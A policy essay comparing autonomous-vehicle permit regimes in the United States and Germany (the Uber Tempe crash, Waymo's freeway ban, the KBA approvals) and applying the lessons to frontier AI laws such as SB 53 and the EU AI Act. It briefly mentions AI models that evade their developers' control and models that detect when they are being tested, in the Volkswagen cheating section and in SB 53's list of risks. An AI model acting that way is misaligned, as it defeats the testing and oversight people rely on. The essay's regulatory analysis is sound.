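In an early challenge to the permit system, Uber refused to apply for a permit and began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco in December 2016, with an employee behind the wheel. California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one able to drive without a person controlling or monitoring it. Uber argued that its cars needed constant monitoring and so did not require a permit, which then cost $150. After a week, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them and criticised California's bureaucracy.

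Arizona then had almost no rules specific to such testing. Ducey had told state agencies to support self-driving cars in an executive order of August 2015. A company with a safety driver in each car needed ordinary registration and insurance but no special permit, and it did not have to tell the state how it would keep its tests safe. On 1 March 2018 Ducey began requiring companies that ran cars with nobody at the wheel to state in writing that the cars met federal standards, could obey traffic law and could stop safely after a failure.

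On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot make rules, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded the history of her movement, so it could not predict her path.

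The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to prevent the car from braking hard at false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Uber relied on the safety driver, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

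The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor supervision of its safety drivers, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The investigators also criticised NHTSA's reliance on voluntary safety self-assessments. Since 2017 the agency had invited developers to publish a document describing how they addressed safety. Uber published its first one in November 2018, eight months after the crash. The NTSB found that few developers had published any, that the documents varied greatly in detail, and that NHTSA had no process for evaluating them. It recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory and evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona require a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive safety drivers, and have independent experts review it. The federal assessments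 are still voluntary. Covington reports that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them, and that companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products.

The Tempe crash is strong evidence against letting companies test without oversight, but weaker evidence that a permit would have saved Herzberg. Uber gave in and obtained a California permit in March 2017, and it was testing in both California and Arizona when the crash happened. California required Uber to train its safety drivers, but did not examine whether its software could handle a pedestrian in the middle of a road or whether anyone was watching the drivers. A permit that required today's safety case would at least raise both questions. Uber also could no longer argue, as it did in 2016, that its cars were not test vehicles because a person was monitoring them, since California's definition now applies whether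 or not someone is.

### Texas and the written declaration

Texas requires authorisation but asks for much less evidence. Its previous law barred cities and state agencies from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) removed the bar on state agencies and kept the one on cities. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 90 days after the detailed rules took effect. Companies that operate automated vehicles commercially have needed an active authorisation from the Texas DMV since 28 May 2026, San Saba News reported in *Texas begins enforcement of commercial automated vehicle requirements* (2026).

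The application consists mainly of contact information, details of the vehicle and a written certification, according to a review by the Office of the Texas Governor. The company declares that the vehicle can obey traffic law, has a recording device, complies with federal law and can stop safely if the system fails. It also certifies that the vehicle has registration and insurance, and that the state police have the company's plan for dealing with emergency crews. The Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* states that there is no fee and an authorisation does not expire.

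This resembles federal self-certification, but the declaration is harder to check. An inspector can measure whether a car stops in 70 metres, but "able to obey traffic law" covers every situation the car might meet. Texas has no test for it, so in practice the state finds out whether the declaration was true by watching the cars. The Texas DMV can suspend or restrict an authorisation, and it opened an online form for public complaints when enforcement began (*Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026). Even so, Texas now knows who is operating these vehicles and can stop them, which is more than Arizona had arranged in advance in 2017.

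### Tesla and the permit a company can avoid

All these rules depend on the car's level of automation, which its manufacturer chooses. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets. Tesla classes the feature as Level 2 because the owner must watch the road, and told the California DMV in 2020 that the city-street version would stay at Level 2 on release. Owners can therefore use it throughout California without Tesla holding an autonomous vehicle permit to test or deploy it.

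A company testing a Level 4 system has to train its safety drivers, check their records and report its mileage and failures, while a Tesla owner who does much the same supervision needs only an ordinary licence. The legal distinction is reasonable in principle, because the owner remains the driver. But the Tempe crash showed how badly even a trained and paid supervisor can do that job, and supervisors have less reason to stay alert when a system rarely makes mistakes.

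In 2025 Tesla started a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area, with employees at the wheel using the same kind of software. The Public Utilities Commission treated it as an ordinary chauffeured service, and Tesla did not need a driverless permit. This was consistent with the rules, though a passenger might easily have thought they were in a robotaxi.

The April 2026 definition gives the DMV somewhat more power to dispute a company's label. An autonomous vehicle is now one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, and the department may consider demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage in deciding whether a car qualifies. The department would still have to show that a feature its maker calls driver assistance meets this definition, and it would be disputing design intent with the company that designed the feature. It has had more success challenging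 advertising. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers about what its systems could do, and Tesla later avoided a halt to its California sales in a dispute over how it marketed Autopilot.

A licensing scheme for frontier AI would have the same gap if it covered only models above some level of capability and let each developer decide which of its models exceeded that level.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

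In November 2026 the DMV used its new intermediate powers against the most experienced operator in the state. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to bar driverless operation on freeways. The DMV's spokesman told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

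Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV can find an imminent hazard without either, because its rules define one as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish.

The restriction left the rest of Waymo's permit in place. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company's rides on city streets continued, as did its freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), although California had no power to require that.

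Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents. In June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and it resumed the rides later in the year. The permit gave California a stronger position after the recall remedy proved inadequate, because the DMV, unlike NHTSA in a contested recall, did not have to prove a defect. Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return to freeways. As of 18 November the department had set no date for a decision.

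The earlier stages had not revealed the fault, however. An applicant for deployment has to identify conditions in which its cars cannot drive reliably, and the rules give construction zones as an example. Waymo had completed every stage and driven tens of millions of miles, but its cars still entered closed roads. The restriction may also make some passengers less safe. Waymo claims an 82 percent reduction in injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers, and if that advantage holds on freeways, some passengers will take a more dangerous ride instead. But road workers face a different risk from passengers, and a lower average crash rate doesn't remove the danger to someone working in a closed lane.

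### Patchworks, lenient states and paperwork

Permits give companies a reason to disclose their data. Companies had little reason to join NHTSA's voluntary AV STEP programme, but in California a company that withholds its data does not get the next permit, and one that submits misleading data can lose the permit it has. Issuing permits in stages also means that the public's exposure grows as evidence accumulates, from a supervised car to a small driverless fleet to a commercial service. Arizona's approach in 2017 neither gave companies this reason to disclose nor tied public exposure to evidence, and Texas does little to tie exposure to evidence.

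The industry has long complained that fifty states could produce fifty sets of rules. In a July 2026 letter to Congress, quoted in *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for a voluntary federal pilot programme that could override state law and "avoid a patchwork". For example, the trucking company Aurora runs driverless lorries between Fort Worth and Phoenix, and extending the route to Los Angeles would take them into a state with different mileage, reporting and safety-case requirements. A company might have to prepare much of the same evidence again, and an older design rule in one state could conflict with a newer one in a neighbouring state.

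A single national standard would be better than a patchwork of state rules if it tested driving. Congress is considering bills that would rely on the manufacturer's own safety case, but for now no federal standard could replace California's review. Overriding the states before one exists would remove the only rules that require a company to present evidence before deployment. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* suggests that cities with early deployments were the first to notice the problems with emergency crews, and that federal rules should draw on their experience. Uniform rules adopted in 2018 might not have covered those problems.

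Companies can choose a more lenient state, as Uber did when it moved to Arizona. Lorry developers had a similar incentive to operate in Texas while California banned their vehicles. Under California's new rules, up to four-fifths of a lorry's required test miles can come from other states, whose residents bear the risk of those tests.

California's strict rules have not driven the industry away. Companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California to NHTSA since 2021, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, which suggests that much of the driving happens there. Companies want to be in San Francisco and Los Angeles because of the customers. The number of companies with California permits to test with a driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, though mergers and failures across the industry could explain much of the decline. A state with a smaller market might find it harder to require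 the same evidence.

Some developers welcome permits because the alternative is a ban. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* quotes Daniel Goff of Kodiak, another driverless-lorry company, praising rules that let innovation proceed with "strong state oversight". In Washington, DC, where automated cars cannot yet operate without a driver, companies supported a bill to create permits but objected to its limits on fleet size and its tax on mileage. Their support is some evidence that compliance is affordable, but weaker evidence that the oversight is strong enough. The Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, have sued California because they think the DMV failed to analyse the economic and human costs of allowing driverless lorries.

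The more serious weakness is that DMV officials mostly review documents. A well-written safety case can describe a poor system, and a department with many other duties may not have the engineers to notice. Outside experts could help, but the DMV is allowed, not required, to consult them.

Changes in where and how the car operates are also more likely to require a new application than changes in its software. A company with a deployment permit has to apply again if it makes any of seven changes, including a new area, a new type of road, different hours and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed. The new application needs an updated safety case and, for an ordinary car, 25,000 more test miles. Replacing the driving software is not on the list, so a company could retrain the whole system and keep driving the same streets under the old permit, although the evidence in its original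 application came from a different version.

Defenders of the system can reply that requiring a new application for every update would delay urgent repairs, and that the DMV can demand information or restrict the fleet if a new version performs badly. That is a fair answer for small corrections. But when a company replaces its software completely, the company is still the first to judge whether the new software is safe.

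## The case for approval before use: Germany's Level 4 law

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving of July 2021 added Level 4 vehicles to the country's Road Traffic Act. It requires a company to get approval for a driverless vehicle and for the streets where it will drive. If the company changes the vehicle after approval, such as by replacing the driving software, it needs official permission before using the change on the road. The technical details are in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022).

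Work on the rules began in September 2019, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's slides, *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). Germany therefore had binding rules for driverless vehicles in under three years, whereas NHTSA took almost ten to finish its brake standard.

### Approving the vehicle, the streets and the registration

The manufacturer first applies to the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, for an operating permit. It submits an operating manual, a description of what the vehicle can do, a plan for protecting it against hackers and a catalogue of test scenarios. It also submits a safety concept, which identifies dangerous situations and explains how the vehicle deals with them. The KBA examines these documents and brings in the federal office for information security to help assess the protection against hackers.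 The KBA's *National type approval for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* also requires a report on the manufacturer's production controls, with an extra module on automated driving.

Unlike the FMVSS, the German requirements describe how a vehicle should drive. It must recognise roadworks, emergency vehicles, police hand signals and worn road markings, and adjust its speed and path to them. When it gives way, it must normally keep the calculated time to collision with whoever has priority above three seconds. Waymo's freeway failures in California involved roadworks and police vehicles, so the German rules would at least have required its application to address both. But most of the requirements set no numerical limit, and the most basic one is that the vehicle must drive safely "in all situations" in its approved area.

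The KBA runs driving tests on the vehicle, which California's DMV does not do, but it selects the test scenarios from a catalogue written by the manufacturer. The tests must include drives in real traffic, and the KBA may deliberately introduce faults or take the vehicle into conditions it was not designed for. The tests must be capable of showing that the vehicle is safer than one with a human driver, though the ordinance includes no measure of how safe a human driver is.

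The second approval covers a defined operating area. An engineer's operating domain might be "urban traffic in central Europe", while the German operating area might be one specific route, according to Herde's (2025) slides for the testing company TÜV SÜD. The law's drafters gave shuttle buses and goods transport as examples of its intended uses, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, proposes the operating area, and the responsible state authority decides whether to approve it after consulting the municipality. The authority checks that the roads suit the vehicle and that operation would not endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does. It can forbid passengers and goods for an initial period, and it must revoke the approval if it learns that the vehicle has driven itself outside the area.

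The last step is registration, for which the keeper presents both approvals and proof of insurance. The registration certificate records that the vehicle may drive itself only in the approved area. A commercial robotaxi service also needs a passenger transport licence (Kizilirmak, 2026, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*).

### The manufacturer's declaration under section 1f

As part of the approval, section 1f of the Road Traffic Act requires the manufacturer to make a binding declaration to the KBA that the vehicle meets the Act's technical requirements. The vehicle must, for example, handle the driving task in its area without human intervention, obey traffic law and detect its own limits. At one of those limits, it must enter a "minimal-risk state", which means stopping in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on. The manufacturer also declares that it has checked the driving function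 against its own safety concept and that the vehicle will still meet the functional requirements as its parts age.

Section 1f also requires the manufacturer to prove to the authorities that the vehicle's electronics are secure against attack throughout development and operation, that its radio link is safe enough, and that the manufacturer has assessed the risks and protected critical parts against them. The manufacturer must offer training to the people who will operate the vehicle and tell the authorities immediately if it discovers tampering.

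The KBA cannot grant a permit based on the manufacturer's declaration alone, because it must also find that the vehicle meets the requirements and that its operation endangers nobody. The declaration is still useful because no series of tests could cover "all situations" or show in advance how a sensor will perform after years of wear. The KBA has to rely partly on the manufacturer for those points, and the declaration makes the manufacturer answerable if its claims were wrong.

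Under the ordinance, the KBA must revoke the permit if a declaration turns out to be incorrect or incomplete, or if the manufacturer falsified test results or withheld important data. This applies whether or not the manufacturer was careless, a question that matters for penalties over a false certificate in the United States. The KBA can also suspend a permit while it investigates and demand access to the vehicle's software and algorithms. Because it can inspect the software and take the whole fleet off the road, the KBA has good reason to give the declaration some weight.

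### The technical supervisor and the stored data

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic assumes that a vehicle has a driver. Partly to comply with it, Germany requires each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving or approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, the vehicle might stop and propose driving around it on the wrong side of the road. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre from the supervisor if it would endanger someone.

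The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, because the vehicle must report when it needs help. The law therefore avoids relying on continuous human attention, which failed in Uber's test car in Tempe, but the supervisor cannot be expected to prevent a crash that develops in a few seconds.

Supervisors need an engineering degree or an equivalent technical qualification, training from the manufacturer and a suitable driving licence. More than three penalty points disqualify them. They can delegate work to people with three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, who must pass a practical test with simulated breakdowns every year. After a vehicle puts itself into the minimal-risk state, the supervisor has to investigate why before letting it continue. The keeper must start each day with a test drive and a check of the brakes, steering and sensors, and carry out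 a full inspection every 90 days.

Section 1g of the Act requires the keeper to store data and hand it to the KBA on request. The data includes the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, the weather, the software version, when automated driving was on, and any commands sent from outside. The keeper must store it whenever the supervisor intervenes, the vehicle swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, or a crash or near-crash occurs. Records of near-crashes are especially valuable because near-crashes are more common than crashes and can reveal a problem before it injures someone.

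### Who does the testing

As in ordinary type approval, the KBA can have a technical service check the documents and test the vehicle, so it does not have to employ every specialist it needs. The best-known technical services in Germany are the TÜV companies, which began as associations for inspecting steam boilers. A state authority can also ask a technical service to assess an operating area, or make the keeper pay for a report.

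In June 2026 the TÜV companies' association tried out such an assessment on Berlin's streets with a research car from the Technical University of Munich. AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren* compared the drive to a driving test for robotaxis. The car completed the drive successfully, and Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* reported that the technology could be in use from 2028.

Technical services supply some of the expertise that a permit office like California's may lack. But in ordinary type approval the manufacturer usually chooses the technical service and pays its fees, so a service known for strictness could lose customers. The authority supervises the services and makes the final decision, which reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

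### Europe's small-series approval

The European Union offers a second route to approval. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, sets requirements for automated driving systems that carry people or goods in a set area or along a fixed route, and for automated parking. Approvals under the regulation are valid in every member state. KBA's *Automated / Fully Automated Driving* lists them among those the authority can grant, but so far only for a small series.

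The small-series limit is 1,500 vehicles a year, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The European Commission said in 2022 that small fleets would provide early experience and that it would develop rules for larger series by July 2024. The limit still applied in May 2026.

The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its operating domain throughout its life, but it does not require separate approval for each operating area. Germany still does, so a company with European approval for its vehicle would also need a German state authority to approve the area.

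The regulation suggests an acceptable risk of about one death in 10 million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁷ an hour. If a vehicle type caused deaths at exactly that rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours would be e^(−T/10,000,000), which falls to 5 percent after about 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day would need roughly four and a half years without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least that safe. An authority cannot test for that long before approval, so it has to judge the manufacturer's argument from simulations, test drives and analysis.

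### Almost four years without an operating permit

When a committee of the German parliament recommended the Act in 2021, it wanted Germany to move from testing to regular operation. On 27 April 2026, almost four years after the ordinance took effect, the KBA told the parliamentary research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. A state can approve an operating area only for a vehicle that already has that permit, so states could not approve any areas for regular operation either.

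Testing has grown much faster. The KBA had approved 91 automated systems for testing by June 2024, only ten of them at about Level 4. By April 2026 it had approved around 250 test vehicles at Level 3 or 4. A test permit normally lasts up to four years, and the KBA can waive many of the usual requirements. But a Level 4 test vehicle needs a supervisor physically present to monitor it throughout, which makes a commercial service expensive to run.

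Several companies expanded their trials during 2026. Moia, a Volkswagen subsidiary, began offering free rides in Hamburg with safety operators on board (Popa, 2026, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*). The Chinese company Momenta received a permit to test Level 4 vehicles throughout Germany (Huang, 2026, *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany*). In November, an automated shuttle called BumbleB also received a test permit (idw, 2026, *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße*).

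The closest thing to regular driverless operation is a cabless lorry that the Swedish company Einride runs for the supermarket chain Lidl near Kassel. Einride says the lorry's KBA permit is the first of its kind in Germany. Kellerhoff (2026) reports in *Lidls fahrerloser Lkw* that it travels about 400 metres between a warehouse and a shop, at night, at no more than 25 km/h and with an escort vehicle. Whatever the legal form of the permit, this is much closer to a trial than to a robotaxi service.

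The Act requires the transport ministry to evaluate the law and report to parliament. In its own review in May 2026, the parliamentary research service found that studies and companies cited the lack of internationally harmonised rules as the main obstacle to selling automated vehicles in large numbers. Companies also feared that Germany's states would apply different procedures, and thought the qualifications required of supervisors and maintenance staff were too demanding. Germany's association of public transport companies argued that an update which only made the ride more comfortable should not trigger a new assessment of the whole system.

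### The argument for asking first

Supporters of prior approval think the company should bear the burden of proof before it exposes the public to a new danger. An American company can keep selling its cars while it disputes a defect with NHTSA, but a German manufacturer can't sell its cars until the KBA approves them. The German manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to answer the KBA's questions quickly and fully.

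Approval can also help the manufacturer. The transport ministry presented the 2021 Act as replacing a collection of individual approvals and exceptions with one legal framework for regular operation. A company that meets the requirements knows it is allowed to operate, and an official decision may persuade cities and passengers to accept vehicles they would otherwise distrust. Kizilirmak similarly defends the slow start as the understandable result of a system that deliberately puts testing and proof of safety before rapid growth.

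Liability still applies to approved vehicles. Under German law, the keeper must compensate people injured by the vehicle even if nobody was at fault, up to €10 million for automated driving, twice the usual limit.

The case for requiring approval before use is strongest where a single failure could be catastrophic, as with the most severe risks from frontier AI. An authority can usually stop a fleet of driverless cars after the first serious crash, but an airliner's first crash may kill hundreds of people.

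### Aircraft certification as a pattern for frontier AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compared AI models with cars and aeroplanes when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He proposed requiring new models to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including tests by outside parties and government experts. Two months earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences.

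Both men ran companies that could afford an approval process better than smaller rivals could, so they had a business interest in supporting one. But the proposals would have bound their own companies first. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took up part of the idea in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced AI system unless they take part in a federal testing programme, but it does not set a standard that systems must pass.

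Aircraft certification goes further. The manufacturer and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agree which rules apply to a new design and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then runs analyses, ground tests and flight tests, some with officials present. The FAA issues a type certificate only when it accepts the results, and it must also approve later changes to the design. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

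Engineers can estimate such a rate for hardware from how often its components fail. They have no comparable rates for software, so the FAA looks at how the company developed it, from written requirements to tested code. Like the FAA, an AI authority could agree with a developer in advance which dangers to investigate and what evidence would justify release. But it could not easily copy the FAA's way of assessing software, because a general-purpose model learns its behaviour from data and its developer cannot trace each response back to a written requirement.

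For that reason, a first version of AI approval would probably resemble the German operating permit more than an aircraft certificate. The developer would submit a safety concept and a binding declaration, and the authority would run some of its own tests but still rely heavily on what the developer chose to disclose. Even that would change the developer's incentives, because it would earn nothing from an unapproved model.

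### Approved cars that cheated

Volkswagen's diesel scandal is the best-known case of a manufacturer deceiving an approval system. From about 2008 the company installed software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them in normal driving. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Many of them had type approval from the KBA.

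Prior approval failed in the United States as well as in Europe. For emissions, unlike safety, carmakers need a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a car there, and the EPA had issued certificates for the Volkswagens.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The Volkswagen Jetta they tested emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. California's air regulator and the EPA then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The approval process had been easy to cheat, but the power to withhold approval helped expose the cheating. According to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted it only after the two agencies made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate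 explanation.

Aircraft certification has failed in a similar way. The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer make some findings on the agency's behalf. In 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding MCAS, a flight-control program that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the program.

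Defenders of prior approval reply that these authorities relied too much on the manufacturer and tested too predictably. Volkswagen knew what the laboratory test would involve. The European Union has since added on-road emissions tests, and the European Commission can now fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the approval rules. The German ordinance for driverless vehicles gives the KBA several of the powers it would need to catch such a trick, including the power to introduce faults deliberately, test vehicles in real traffic and access the software.

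This answer is good but incomplete. A test in varied real traffic is harder to detect than a fixed laboratory cycle, and a rule that requires the KBA to revoke a permit for a false declaration makes cheating riskier. But the KBA still chooses scenarios from the manufacturer's catalogue, and access to millions of lines of code helps only if someone knows what to look for. Outsiders exposed the Volkswagen fraud because they could hire or buy the cars and test them without permission. An approval system for AI would need similar independent testing, especially for models that can detect when someone is testing them.

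### Caution or lost benefit

Nobody yet knows whether the German system prevents dangerous driverless vehicles from entering service, because almost no one has tried to operate them under it without an escort or a person on board. The lack of German scandals like those at Uber and Cruise is therefore weak evidence for prior approval. Companies have found the faults of driverless vehicles mainly by driving them extensively, and most of that driving has happened outside Germany. Kizilirmak counts more than 8,000 commercial robotaxis in over 20 cities in countries such as the United States and China.

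Critics see the lack of permits as a sign that Germany has lost both an industry and the safety that came with it. Andreas Herrmann, a professor at the University of St Gallen, told AUTO BILD in November 2026 that the country had been "almost left behind" in autonomous driving. Moia has complained that Europe focuses heavily on regulation while the United States and China benefit from leaner rules.

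The immediate loss of safety is probably small. Germany has about 290,000 crashes with injuries a year over roughly 700 billion vehicle kilometres, or around 0.4 per million kilometres. If 1,500 robotaxis each replaced 80,000 kilometres of average human driving a year, that driving would have led to about 50 such crashes. The 82 percent reduction Waymo claims would prevent around 40 of them. The number would be higher in cities, where crashes are more frequent, and much higher for a fleet of hundreds of thousands. The loss would be more serious if slow approval kept Germany from ever reaching that scale.

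It is also unclear how much of the delay the law caused. In *Autonomous driving in Germany*, the journalist Schwarzer argues that the legal framework is not holding the technology back. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both had approval for Level 3 systems but decided in 2026 to stop offering them because they cost too much and too few customers wanted them. Volkswagen plans to start series production of its driverless van only in 2027, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026).

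Waymo may provide a better test. In September 2026 it announced that it would begin test drives in Munich and aimed to open a commercial service there in late 2027. It already operates at scale in the United States, so a long wait for its German permits would be harder to blame on immature technology. The KBA will also be able to compare the company's declaration with a long public record of its cars' behaviour.

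## The case for published safety commitments: frontier AI law today

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to write down how they manage the most serious risks, publish at least part of that plan, and follow it. Developers do not have to get official approval or pass a government test before releasing a model.

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

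### How the laws took shape

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have created a state board to oversee frontier developers and set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch". To answer the bill's opponents, legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

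New York's law went through a similar process. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. It omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Much of the amended text matches California's word for word (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026).

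The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, but gives little detail on how. Independent experts therefore drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the 2023 proposal *Frontier AI Regulation*, was one of the vice-chairs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

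Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but the AI Act binds them either way. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, and the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they do. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that leaves out a chapter loses the benefits of signing for that part of the law and must show compliance some other way.

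Congress could still override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Their draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models, which would bring American law closer to prior approval.

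Neither draft was law in mid-September. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order cannot repeal a state law.

### Which developers have to comply

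SB 53 applies to companies that train a "frontier model". The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same thresholds. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. It presumes that models above this level pose "systemic risk" and applies its strictest duties to them.

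The developer is the first to decide whether it has crossed the threshold, because outsiders can only estimate how much computing power it used. Carmakers similarly choose the level of automation for their own vehicles. But a court could determine the number of computing operations from company records, whereas a vehicle's level of automation depends on what its engineers intended.

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed. SB 53 creates no such register, but it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions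 each year and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. As training becomes more efficient, a new model below the threshold may match an older one above it. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that another law might then be needed.

### What a developer has to write

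Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
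- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The framework must explain the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the protections the developer would then apply, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must also explain how it protects its unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds.

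SB 53 leaves developers to set the thresholds and choose the protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that it asks developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessments but does not have to commission any.

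A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The framework is the company's promise about how it will behave, while the report describes what it did for a particular model.

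New York's framework covers the same ten subjects as California's, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's wording appears stricter, though no court has yet decided how much stricter.

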